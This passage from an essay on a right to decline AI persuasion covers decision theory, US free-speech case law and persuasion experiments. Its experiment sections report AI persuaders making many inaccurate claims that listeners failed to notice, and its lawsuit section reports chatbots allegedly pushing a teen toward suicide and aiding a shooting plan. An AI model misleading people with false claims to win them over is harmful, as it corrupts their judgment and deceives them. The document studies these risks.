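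Skill can also affect the estimate directly. In *Change My View*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia model evidence as changing a belief only through background assumptions, such as whether its source is reliable. They also studied 3,051 debates on a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and credit any reply that changes it. Replies that conceded a point or showed empathy were more likely to succeed, while those that challenged the person's assumptions were less likely to. Even logical reasoning and evidence had a slightly negative association with success. A language model labelled the replies, with limited human checking, and politeness or the choice of topic might explain the pattern.

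Freeborn and colleagues see concession mainly as a way to help people use shared evidence. But they also think empathy lowers a listener's vigilance, and it could presumably do so even when the speaker is untrustworthy. In the judge example, a charming prosecutor could lower the judge's estimate of f without lowering f itself. A campaign's chatbot can do the same by being patient and conceding small points.

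However, a system's ability isn't always a reason to refuse to listen. If the system is also honest, f is close to 0 and a judge who refuses to listen loses as much as 30 percentage points of accuracy. The value of refusing also depends on how accurate her existing opinion is. Suppose 60% of defendants were guilty but she still assumed that 30% were. If she refused to listen and acquitted everyone, she would be right 40% of the time, compared with 60% if she trusted a prosecutor who implicated everyone. So people who start out badly wrong may gain even from a persuader who says the same thing regardless of the truth.

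### Arguments a listener cannot assess

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay on Slate Star Codex, the blogger Scott Alexander describes being persuaded by one contradictory argument after another. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, and found it obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed just as obviously correct, as did the rebuttals to those, and so on for several more rounds. He stopped switching sides after reading other cranks, several of whom seemed to have practically proved theories that contradicted one another. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the professors instead of weighing the arguments himself.

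He defends this as correct reasoning about probability. If he would find a false argument just as convincing as a true one, then finding an argument convincing gives him no evidence that it is true, and he should keep the opinion he had. The judge is in this situation when f is 1 and she knows it. A voter could run a similar test on herself by asking an assistant for the best possible case for each candidate. If both cases seem overwhelming, she has learned that feeling convinced is weak evidence on this subject, at least when an AI makes the argument.

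But Alexander's policy is to ignore such arguments, not to refuse to hear them. If someone insists on telling him about the Bronze Age, he will agree that the argument makes complete sense and then not change his mind. People who can reliably do this don't need a right to decline persuasion, except to save time. The right matters more to people who expect to be convinced anyway, as the young Alexander was in every round. They foresee that they won't revise their beliefs as Good's theorem requires, so the theorem gives them no reason to listen.

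The risk of listening depends on who is likely to be talking. Suppose the judge knows that she will believe any prosecutor she hears, and that he either is perfectly honest or implicates everybody. Listening gives her better odds than refusing only if the chance that he is honest is above 4/7, or about 57%. Many people would put the chance that their doctor is honest well above that, and the chance that a campaign's chatbot is honest somewhat below it.

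Alexander thinks that for most people, most of the time, taking every convincing idea seriously is the wrong strategy. He admits that people who never learn to distrust arguments, though more likely to end up as terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, are also the only ones who can find out that something everyone takes for granted is wrong. Distrusting arguments also protects whatever a person happened to believe first. As he points out, the claim that astrology doesn't work sounds weird to people who grew up among believers in it.

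Someone who stops weighing arguments has to rely on something else, which persuaders can also exploit. In a later post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander recommends trusting experts over one's own judgment as a first approximation, but warns that this encourages everyone to pose as the experts. He cites a *New York Times* article that reported that only 36% of economists supported school vouchers and strongly implied that most were opposed. In fact, 19% were opposed, and the others were unsure or hadn't answered. A chatbot could use a true percentage to mislead a voter in the same way, and this would work best on someone who had sensibly decided to defer to economists.

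### Being out of reach

Good's theorem also assumes that looking at the evidence doesn't change what anyone else does, which is often false in bargaining. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argues that being more intelligent or more skilled in debate is not always an advantage in a negotiation, and that someone who can't receive messages may be better off. A threat has to reach its target, so a racketeer can't sell protection to a customer he never finds at home. But this works only if the customer becomes unreachable before the racketeer commits himself to the threat.

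Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, adds that the person making the threat must know that it can't reach its target, since otherwise he may make it anyway and then have to carry it out. In his example from Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*, Angelo is holding a man prisoner and has no reason to torture him until the man's sister comes to plead for his life. Angelo can then use the threat of torture to coerce her, so she would have been better off if he had never learned who she was.

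Threatening someone isn't the same as giving them reasons, so the lesson applies most directly when an AI is bargaining with someone. Suppose a tenant is negotiating her rent with a landlord's chatbot that argues much better than she does. If she makes a final offer and visibly stops taking messages until the deadline, the chatbot's skill in debate no longer helps the landlord. But he may have committed himself to a higher figure in the meantime, and then there is no deal.

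A refusal that persuaders know about could also help the voter, because a campaign gains nothing by preparing a case for someone who will never read it. In Schelling's account, the secret ballot protects voters from bribes and threats because secrecy is compulsory. If a voter could choose to prove how she had voted, someone could pressure her into proving it. Similarly, if she can lift her refusal whenever she likes, a good persuader might talk her into lifting it.

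This is in tension with the advice that follows from Good's theorem, which is to keep refusals easy to lift because the next piece of evidence may be worth having. One compromise would let her lift a refusal at any time but delay the change by a day, so that she isn't deciding in the middle of a conversation. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has gone further and proposed shielding people's deliberation more generally.

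### The charge of dogmatism

If a voter may refuse arguments because they might mislead her, it seems that a flat-earther may do the same. Philosophers have discussed a version of this problem since Saul Kripke raised it in a 1972 lecture, and Gilbert Harman published an influential statement of it the following year. Beddor's *The Toxin and the Dogmatist* gives an everyday example. You know you left a book on your desk, because you saw it there this morning. If it is there, any evidence that it isn't must be misleading, and it seems sensible to disregard evidence you know is misleading. So if a colleague tells you she has just checked your desk and the book is gone, you should ignore her. By this reasoning, anyone who knows anything may ignore all future evidence against it.

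Harman answers that new evidence can destroy the knowledge. Suppose knowing something requires at least 95% confidence, and you were 96% confident about where the book was. Your colleague's report lowers your confidence below 95%, so you no longer know where the book is, and you no longer know that her report is misleading.

Kripke pointed out that this doesn't deal with resolving in advance, while you still know something is true, not to be swayed by contrary evidence. Beddor distinguishes resolving to disregard such evidence from resolving to avoid it, for example by hiring an "epistemic bodyguard" to keep it away. A right to decline persuasion by AI would serve roughly the same purpose as the bodyguard.

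Beddor argues that it is irrational to intend to do something if you know it will be irrational when the time comes. The argument draws on Gregory Kavka's puzzle in which a billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a mildly harmful toxin the next afternoon. By the afternoon you will either have the money or not, so you will have no reason to drink. Since you know this at midnight, you can't rationally intend to drink. In the same way, you can't rationally intend to disregard evidence if you know that disregarding it will be irrational. Beddor thinks that avoiding the evidence is irrational too, but acknowledges that this explanation doesn't obviously apply there, because someone who never receives the evidence can't respond to it irrationally.

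Good's theorem shows that people who revise their beliefs correctly can't expect to lose by looking at free evidence, which counts against avoiding it. If you are 96% confident, there is a 4% chance that you are wrong, and the evidence might reveal it. The dogmatist mistakenly treats 96% as if it were 100%.

Some philosophers defend a little dogmatism. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) argues that it may not be irrational to ignore all evidence against something you actually know, if your main goal is to keep true beliefs and avoid false ones. Kripke himself conceded that this strategy is sometimes rational. But people who only think they know something will apply the rule just as confidently, so it does little to help a voter decide whether to refuse to hear an argument. Veber treats the paradox as a question about what policy an inquirer should adopt, and recommends following the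 argument wherever it leads. That is good advice for people who can tell good arguments from bad ones, but Alexander found Velikovsky's arguments as convincing as the rebuttals.

The dogmatist refuses because he is sure that the conclusion is false. The judge who distrusts the investigation objects only to the source, and she could do so without any opinion about the defendant. A voter can tell which kind of reason she has by asking whether she would also refuse a chatbot that agreed with her. If she blocks only the opposing candidate's chatbot, she is probably protecting a conclusion, but she has a much better claim to be protecting her judgment if she blocks her own candidate's too.

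A refusal on these grounds is therefore rational if she can't tell how the persuader selects its material, expects it to convince her whether or not it is right, and has a better way to find out. Becoming unreachable before a negotiation is also rational, whatever she thinks of the other side's arguments. Refusing to hear a claim she could easily check, such as how a candidate voted on a particular bill, is much harder to justify. And if she refuses the chatbots, stops reading the news, and stops talking to people who disagree with her, she is like the judge who acquits everyone, because her accuracy depends entirely on whether she was right to begin with.

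## What the law says about unwilling listeners

A voter may have good reasons to refuse a chatbot's arguments, but those reasons don't oblige a campaign to stop sending them. A law could, though in the United States it would have to be compatible with the First Amendment, which bars the government from abridging freedom of speech. The amendment restrains the government and not private speakers, so the voter has no constitutional right to make the campaign leave her alone. American courts have considered whether legislatures may create such a right by statute mainly in disputes about door-to-door canvassing, mail and speech on pavements.

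### The householder decides

The city of Struthers, Ohio, made it an offence to knock on doors or ring doorbells to hand out leaflets. A local court fined a Jehovah's Witness $10 for doing so to advertise a religious meeting. The city argued that many residents worked night shifts and slept during the day, and that burglars often posed as canvassers. In *Martin v. City of Struthers* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the leafleter. The householder in this case had been more irritated than pleased, but the ordinance also banned visits that residents would have welcomed, so it substituted the city's judgment for theirs. The Court suggested punishing only people who call at a home after the householder has made it clear that they don't want callers, which leaves the decision "with the homeowner himself". It also called door-to-door leafleting "essential to the poorly financed causes of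 little people", and a campaign that can't afford many canvassers might now make the same argument for its chatbot.

*Rowan v. U.S. Post Office Department* (1970) concerned a law that Congress passed in 1967, after complaints to the Postmaster General about mailed sexual advertising had risen from 50,000 to 250,000 a year. Anyone who received an advertisement that they considered "erotically arousing or sexually provocative" could have the Postmaster General order the sender to stop writing to them and delete their name from its mailing lists. Publishers, mail-order companies and mailing-list brokers sued, arguing that the law violated their right to communicate.

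The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law. A lower court had thought that an order barred only similar advertisements, but the Supreme Court held that it barred all further mail from that sender. It also held that no official could second-guess the householder's opinion of the first advertisement, so she could use the law to stop even a dry goods catalogue. The Court reasoned that her power had to be unlimited because someone would have to enforce any limits. If an order covered only similar material, she would have to keep checking her mail, and the Postmaster General would have to judge the content of each new item, which would look a lot like censorship.

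The Court acknowledged that householders might shut out ideas they ideally ought to consider, but said that nobody is entitled to press "even 'good' ideas on an unwilling recipient". So even if Mill was right that people should listen to their opponents, those opponents have no right to send mail to a householder who has refused it.

The law applied only if the first item was an advertisement for something on sale, so a candidate's leaflet would not have been enough. Enforcement was slow. A sender that kept writing more than 30 days after receiving an order could have a hearing, and then the government could ask a court to order compliance. Only a sender that ignored the court risked punishment. Justice William Brennan agreed with the ruling but saw possible constitutional difficulties if parents used the law to block mail to 18-year-old children living at home, according to MTSU's *Rowan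 v. U.S. Post Office Department*. The ruling is easiest to defend when people refuse mail only for themselves.

In *Frisby v. Schultz* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a town to protect unwilling listeners at home without requiring them to ask. In the spring of 1985, groups of between 11 and more than 40 opponents of abortion picketed a doctor's home in Brookfield, Wisconsin, at least six times in a month. The town then banned picketing outside homes. The Court said there was "no right to force speech into the home of an unwilling listener", but it upheld the ban only after interpreting it to cover just picketing focused on a particular residence. Protesters could still march through the neighbourhood, knock on doors, and write to or phone residents.

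Brennan dissented because he thought the town could have limited the size, hours and noise of the protests, and that a lone person silently carrying a sign would then not be intrusive. He also noted the trial court's finding that the protesters wanted to reach the public as well as the doctor. Justice John Paul Stevens objected that the ban applied even where residents didn't mind the picketing. On that point *Frisby* is hard to reconcile with *Martin*, since Brookfield, like Struthers, made the decision for all its residents.

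### One listener or many

Bhagwat (2025), in *Respecting Listeners' Autonomy*, argues that these cases depend less on the home than the Court thinks, and more on whether anyone else is listening. Using terms credited to the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, Bhagwat distinguishes one-to-one speech, which addresses a particular person, from one-to-many speech, which is available to the public or a large part of it. If one offended person could stop a speech in a park, everyone else would lose the chance to hear it, and unpopular ideas would disappear from public debate. But if a speaker's only listener has said no, stopping him doesn't prevent anyone else from hearing him. He can still publish the same ideas, and she will probably come across them.

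Bhagwat sees speech as a joint activity, so nobody has a right to a conversation with an unwilling listener, just as nobody has a right to join a club whose members don't want them. On this view, the state can give listeners a way to say no and penalise speakers who carry on regardless. It may not decide for listeners which speech is unwelcome, even when it could guess correctly, and courts should require a clear refusal from the listener. Outside the home, Bhagwat would make refusals expire so that people can change their minds, perhaps after an hour or two face to face and after weeks or months online.

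This goes further than current law. In *Cohen v. California* (1971), the Supreme Court held that people who disliked the vulgar anti-draft slogan on a man's jacket could avert their eyes. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), it protected a church that had picketed a soldier's funeral. Bhagwat accepts the *Snyder* ruling because the church was addressing the public and the soldier's father didn't see what the signs said until he watched television that evening.

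Bhagwat is more critical of *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), where a man kept sending Facebook messages to a local musician even though she repeatedly blocked him. The Court treated this as a case about threats, and required proof that he had consciously disregarded the risk of frightening her. Bhagwat thinks that, under a properly drafted law, continuing to write to someone who had made it clear she wanted him to stop should have been enough to convict him.

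Bhagwat suggests that people who keep addressing an unwilling listener have often stopped trying to convince her and want to hurt her instead. This argument doesn't fit a very capable AI, because a campaign that sends a fifth message may sincerely hope to win her vote, and that hope becomes more reasonable as its chatbot gets better at arguing. The comparison with a club doesn't have this problem, because a club may turn away even an applicant who would have been good for it.

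Bhagwat also admits that his proposal has drawbacks. People would encounter fewer ideas they dislike, and a right that they have to invoke may be least useful to those with little power, who may not know they can refuse or may be afraid to.

### Whether the rules must ignore content

American courts are very suspicious of laws that treat speech differently based on its content. Brookfield's first ban on picketing exempted labour disputes, and the town repealed it after eight days because the Supreme Court had already struck down a similar ban. The law in *Rowan* mentioned sexual advertising, but it was neutral in practice because a householder could use it against anything a seller had sent her.

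In *Hill v. Colorado* (2000), the Supreme Court upheld a law that barred people near clinics from coming within eight feet of someone, without consent, to protest, educate or counsel. Justice Antonin Scalia argued in dissent that any law against unwelcome communication is based on content, even if it looks neutral, because it depends on how listeners react to the message. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), all the justices accepted that a law aimed at listeners' reactions would be based on content. Bhagwat agrees with Scalia that Colorado shouldn't have chosen which speech was unwelcome, but thinks the objection fails when listeners choose for themselves.

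Strict content neutrality could also be too demanding, because it would threaten some harassment laws. Telephone harassment laws often single out lewd calls, and workplace harassment law singles out certain insults. An employee can't forbid a colleague to speak to her at all, because they have to work together, so the law has to specify which remarks are off limits. One way to save such laws is to let them distinguish by content when they regulate unwanted one-to-one speech, provided there is no realistic chance that the government is trying to suppress an idea.

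The outcome of this dispute would affect how legislators could draft a right to decline persuasion by AI. If the voter can stop all messages from a campaign, nobody has to read them to check compliance. If she can stop the persuasion but keep the information, a court will have to distinguish the two, which is the job the Supreme Court didn't want to give the Postmaster General. A law that covered only AI messages would fall between these options. It would depend on how a campaign produces its messages rather than on what they argue, but a judge might still ask why the legislature had exempted human canvassers.

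### The state as persuader and as censor

Corbin (2009), in *The First Amendment Right Against Compelled Listening*, argues for a right not to listen, which would work mainly against the state. American law already protects the rights to speak, to listen and not to speak, and Corbin thinks the values behind them also support a right not to listen. The main examples are compulsory diversity training and laws that make women hear the state's views before having an abortion.

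Corbin offers two versions of the right. The stricter one applies whenever the state imposes its message on people who can't get away from it. The looser one would allow the state to make people listen to factual, secular information if it clearly helped them make their own decision. Under either version, a benefits office probably couldn't make claimants sit through a chatbot's defence of the government's welfare policy, but under the looser one it could make them read an accurate explanation of their options. Bhagwat supports such a right but notes that it can't be absolute, because airline passengers have to listen to the safety announcement. To Bhagwat's knowledge, the Supreme Court has never addressed the question.

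The state can also go wrong by deciding what people would rather not receive. Under a 1962 law, the Post Office held back unsealed foreign mail that officials classed as "communist political propaganda". It sent the addressee a card, and if she didn't return it within 20 days, the Post Office destroyed the item and assumed she wanted nothing similar in future. Corliss Lamont, a pamphlet publisher, sued after the Post Office detained his copy of the *Peking Review*.

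In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to request delivery of foreign mail the government considered communist propaganda. The Court reasoned that some people would be afraid to ask. A schoolteacher without tenure, for example, might expect trouble for requesting something the government had condemned. Justice Brennan added that people who didn't want such mail could already tell the Post Office not to deliver it. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Listeners' Rights in the Time of Propaganda*, the Court had never before struck down an act of Congress on First Amendment grounds.

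The law in *Lamont* required people to opt in to receive ideas the state disliked, whereas the law in *Rowan* let listeners opt out by request. An opt-in that covered all automated messages might still be constitutional, because it would not mark out any opinion as suspect, and asking for such messages would reveal little about a person's politics. But Congress could hardly require an opt-in only for chatbots that argue for socialism.

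### A text, an assistant and a search summary

A campaign chatbot's text to a voter is one-to-one speech. The campaign may send the first text if she hasn't objected. On Bhagwat's view, a law could penalise the campaign for texting her again after she objects. The same view would also support do-not-call registers and rules against spam texts. The campaign might reply that *Rowan* protected the home, while the voter may be reading her phone on a bus. It might also reply that the senders in *Rowan* were selling things, while courts protect political speech most strongly. *Martin* weakens the second reply, because the Court was protecting a religious leafleter there and still said that cities could punish callers who ignored a householder's wishes.

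The number of texts matters too. Corbin explains that courts protect a "captive audience" only if people can't readily avoid a message and shouldn't have to. The Supreme Court usually considers written messages easy to avoid, and once called the trip from letterbox to bin an acceptable burden. A single text is like a leaflet offered by someone standing still, but a chatbot that writes again whenever she ignores it is more like a speaker who follows her down the street, who is harder to avoid.

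The law in *Rowan* also bound a sender's agents. A similar rule for texts could therefore apply to the vendor that runs the campaign's chatbot, though perhaps not to the vendor's work for other candidates.

The second case is an assistant that gives unrequested advice. Suppose the voter asks her assistant to explain a ballot measure, and it adds that she ought to vote for it. This is also one-to-one speech, but she started the conversation and wants most of what the assistant writes. A refusal like the one in *Rowan* would silence the assistant completely, which is more than she wants, and she can already do that by closing the app. If the law let her refuse only the advice, someone would have to decide whether each disputed answer contained any. She is rather like the employee who needs to keep talking to her colleague. An instruction such as "don't recommend how I should vote" might be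 specific enough for a court to enforce, but "don't try to influence me" probably wouldn't be.

A search engine that shows every searcher the same AI summary of the measure is engaging in one-to-many speech, and one searcher's objection can't justify removing the summary for everybody. But unlike a speaker in a park, the search engine can hide the summary from the searcher who objects and still show it to others, so the usual reason for letting the speaker prevail doesn't apply. She can also scroll past the summary, which makes her claim less urgent. If the summary draws on her past searches, it starts to look like speech addressed to her.

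A law requiring an off switch for AI summaries would still interfere with the company's choices about what to display. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that the First Amendment strongly protects such choices by social media platforms. Bhagwat discusses a proposal to require those platforms to let users pick their own filtering software, and thinks it might be defensible because users, not the state, would choose what to see. The same argument could support a law requiring the off switch.

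### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

These rulings all concerned messages from people. If a chatbot's output isn't speech at all, governments can restrict it much more freely. An early test was *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued the developers of Character.AI, a chatbot service, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, alleging that its chatbots had pushed him towards it. The developers wanted the court to dismiss the suit, according to The Star's *In lawsuit over teen's death, US judge rejects arguments* (2025).

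The two sides disagreed about whether speech needs a human speaker. According to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, Garcia argued that output is speech only if it reflects a human intention to communicate. She relied partly on an old case in which the court doubted that Blackie, a talking cat, had free speech rights. The company called that precedent "misplaced".

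Judge Anne Conway let most of the suit proceed in May 2025. She was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". But she found that the company could assert its users' First Amendment right to receive it, as Value the Markets' *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* reported. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, by the free speech group FIRE, criticises her First Amendment analysis as cursory. FIRE favours treating output as speech. So does AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, and so does Barthold (2026), who thinks the alternative would let the government determine what AI may say, in *AI and the First Amendment*.

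The parties settled before the court gave a final answer. Mealey's *Family Settles AI Chatbot Negligence Suit Against Character Technologies* (2026) reported in January that the judge had dismissed the suit, and Legal Newsline reported that the company and the other families had settled in principle. The issue has also come up in lawsuits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. A victim's widow says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, and argues that the First Amendment can't protect OpenAI (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the shooting, arguing that ChatGPT isn't a product and that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

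The answer may matter less to unwilling listeners than to these companies. A candidate who texts voters through a chatbot is a human speaker using a tool, so the candidate would have a free speech claim even if Character.AI didn't. The right that Conway recognised belongs to users who want the output. That right would be a serious obstacle to a general ban on persuasive chatbots, but it does little to help a company against a user who has told it to stop.

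### Freedom of thought and proposed new rights

In international human rights law, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects listeners' freedom of thought in Article 18 and their right to hold opinions without interference in Article 19. The treaty binds the states that have joined it. They may sometimes restrict how people express their beliefs, but never the thoughts and opinions themselves. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, interprets it as prohibiting any effort to coerce people into holding or not holding an opinion. The committee's interpretations carry weight but aren't binding. The United States joined in 1992 but declared that the treaty's main articles don't create rights directly enforceable in American courts, so the treaty would be of little use to the voter there.

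Because this protection is absolute, lawyers have to define interference narrowly, or every advertisement would violate it. Coercion counts as interference, and hidden manipulation perhaps should too. Honest persuasion almost certainly doesn't count, however skilled the persuader is, and neither article mentions a right to refuse it.

The European Court of Human Rights came closer to the problem of persuasion between unequals in two cases from Greece, where trying to convert people could be a crime. In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), it ruled for a Jehovah's Witness whom Greek courts had convicted after he discussed religion with a woman at her home. In *Larissis and Others v. Greece* (1998), air force officers had tried to convert civilians and lower-ranking airmen. The Court accepted the convictions over the airmen, partly because a subordinate may find it hard to withdraw from a conversation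 a superior has started, but rejected those over the civilians, who were under no such pressure.

These judgments are binding law for Greece and guide courts elsewhere in Europe. They allow a state to protect people from a persuader who has power over them, but don't require it to. The officers' power came from their rank, not from their skill at arguing, so the reasoning would apply more easily to an employer's chatbot that lectures staff about a union vote than to a campaign's chatbot, which a voter can ignore without risking her job.

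Other documents are advice or proposals. In 2019 the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers warned in a non-binding declaration that personalised algorithmic persuasion could affect people's ability to form opinions independently. ODIHR, the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, discussed freedom of thought in a 2026 report, which is also non-binding. European data protection law is binding, but it gives people rights over the use of their data, not over persuasion as such.

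The legal scholar Stefano Faraoni has proposed a new right to mental self-determination in response to technologies that use personal data to steer people's choices. The right would be most useful against hidden influence. It would help people decline honest persuasion only if self-determination included deciding whose arguments to hear. A court would then face the same questions about content and willing listeners that American judges have faced.

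The international lawyer Yuval Shany has proposed a right to human-to-human interaction, which would depend on whether the other party is a human or a machine. It could help a voter who is happy to talk to a volunteer but not to a chatbot, without her having to show that the chatbot was manipulative or even persuasive. It would not help someone who also wants to avoid the volunteer.

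## Experiments on how persuasive AI is

A right to deal with humans instead of machines would matter more if machines were better at changing people's minds. In December 2025, a review of the early studies found that AI and humans were about equally persuasive. Six months later, researchers reported that AI had shifted listeners' views more than champion debaters had. Such experiments also give a rough idea of what a voter avoids and what she loses by refusing AI persuasion.

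### Contests with human persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. They registered their plans for all four before collecting any data. The first three were about British policies. Nobody told the listeners whether their persuader was a human or an AI.

The researchers tried to give the human persuaders a fair chance. They recruited 132 ordinary people from a survey site and the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the policies, and paid them for about eight hours of research. Finally, they hired 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations. The best persuader in each group except the ordinary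 people could win £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their shift, in percentage points | AI's lead over them (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

A listener who insisted on human persuaders would therefore still shift their views, but by a third to two-thirds less on average. The researchers also estimated each human persuader's effect in the first two experiments, in case the averages hid a few exceptional individuals. The best one moved listeners by 9.9 points, four points less than AI did. AI was more persuasive than humans on all ten policies. Its advantage was larger among listeners who initially disagreed with the policy, perhaps partly because people who already agree have less room to move.

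In the fourth experiment, listeners received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. They first talked either to Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, which had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per listener and the AI by 21.3 pence. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave larger amounts. But it is easy to give away a pound you have just been given, so the result may not carry over to a monthly direct debit.

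### Speed, length and the number of claims

The second experiment tested whether people could catch up. Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them chat with the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote slightly longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could be chance, and AI still led them by 4.1 points.

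When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Without those limits, its 294-word replies normally arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. The number of turns hardly changed, so the main difference was the amount of text the AI wrote, which fell from an average of roughly 1,900 words per conversation to about 350.

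Hackenburg and colleagues think that AI does better because it makes more factual claims that someone could check. The restricted AI made about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Listeners thought its arguments were weaker and felt they had learned less, and these ratings fell nearly twice as much as ratings of how understood they felt. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far listeners moved. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, which suggests that false claims also helped.

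This is good evidence that volume matters, but the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The restriction changed speed, length and number of claims together, so it doesn't separate their effects. The figures for the coached debaters also imply that they made only about five claims per conversation, yet they persuaded listeners as much as the restricted AI did with 12, so humans seem to persuade more with each claim.

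It is also unclear why extra claims persuade people. Each one might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular listener. Or listeners might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. If so, the voter has good reason to refuse, because the length of the list is weak evidence about the policy. But if the list helps her find the argument she cares about, she loses that help by refusing. She might prefer a slower, terser chatbot to none, if anyone could enforce the limits.

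Listeners were also poor judges of accuracy. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had a correlation of 0.05 with how strongly the listener felt that their partner had lied or made things up (0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one). Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. So a voter who plans to stop listening once a chatbot starts lying to her probably won't notice when it does.

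### What makes one chatbot more persuasive than another

The explanation based on claims came from an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). It tested 19 models on 707 political issues and collected nearly 77,000 responses from adults in the UK. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved listeners by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from research on human persuaders did worse than this basic instruction: reframing the issue in terms of the listener's moral values, and the non-judgmental canvassing method that Marshall criticises.

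Personal data made little difference to how persuasive the models were. The researchers gave some models the listener's starting opinion and reasons for it, and trained others on details such as age and party as well. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1 point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

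Some evidence points the other way. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) cites a debating experiment with 900 people, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 with personal data had 81% higher odds of persuading someone than a human without the data. But that comparison mixes the effect of the data with the effect of using AI. On balance, a voter who accepts arguments but refuses to have them tailored to her would avoid very little persuasion in a single conversation. She may still want to refuse tailoring to protect her privacy, or because she worries about scare tactics.

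Training mattered more than size. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed in persuasiveness by about 3 points, roughly twice what the researchers would expect from using ten times as much computing power. The researchers also built a program that predicted which of at least 12 draft replies would move the listener most, and sent only that one. With this program, a small, freely available model went from about 6 points to 9, matching or beating an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A right to decline persuasion that bound only the largest developers would not protect people from a campaign that ran a model like this itself.

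The more persuasive settings tended to be less accurate. Overall, 81% of claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, but for one version of GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to concentrate on information. The errors may not have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive, which suggests the errors were mostly a by-product of making so many claims. The researchers estimated that a system with all the most effective settings would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

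### Why other studies found smaller effects

By contrast, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, December 2025) found that AI was 0.02 standard deviations more persuasive than humans, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. It combined 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The results varied a great deal between studies, and some found humans more persuasive.

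Humans and AI could both have moved people by the same amount, so this result doesn't mean that AI failed to persuade anyone. The review's search ended in May 2025. Five of its 12 estimates came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven came from a single written message rather than a conversation. Tadepalli argues that newer studies find AI ahead because they use frontier models in live conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues also told their AI to use the information-heavy approach that had worked best in the 2025 study, a finding that earlier researchers didn't have.

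Some direct evidence suggests that conversation makes AI more persuasive. In the *Science* study, talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. Dalmiere and colleagues found that personalised texts from GPT-4 on ten political issues changed opinions no more than a neutral text did. However, Argyle and colleagues found that interactive messages were not clearly better than a generic one, so conversation may not always help.

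The review can't establish what explains the differences. When Hölbling and colleagues tested the model, the format and the topic separately, none had a significant effect. When they analysed all three together, conversations did better than single messages, but GPT-3 also did better than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. They warn that 12 estimates are too few for an analysis with so many factors.

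How far an AI shifts opinions probably also depends on the topic. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans chatted with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Support for the AI's candidate rose by about 2–3 points on a 0 to 100 scale, more than the average effect of political advertising. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, opinions shifted by at least 10 points. Most voters had firm opinions about Trump, but fewer had thought much about psychedelics. Opinions about a little-known candidate for Congress may be more like those about psychedelics, so the voter with a campaign chatbot on her phone could well shift by more than 3 points.

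Nature Asia reports that participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. It evidently persuaded some of them anyway. A law that only required campaigns to disclose their chatbots would therefore protect voters less fully than a right to refuse to talk to them.

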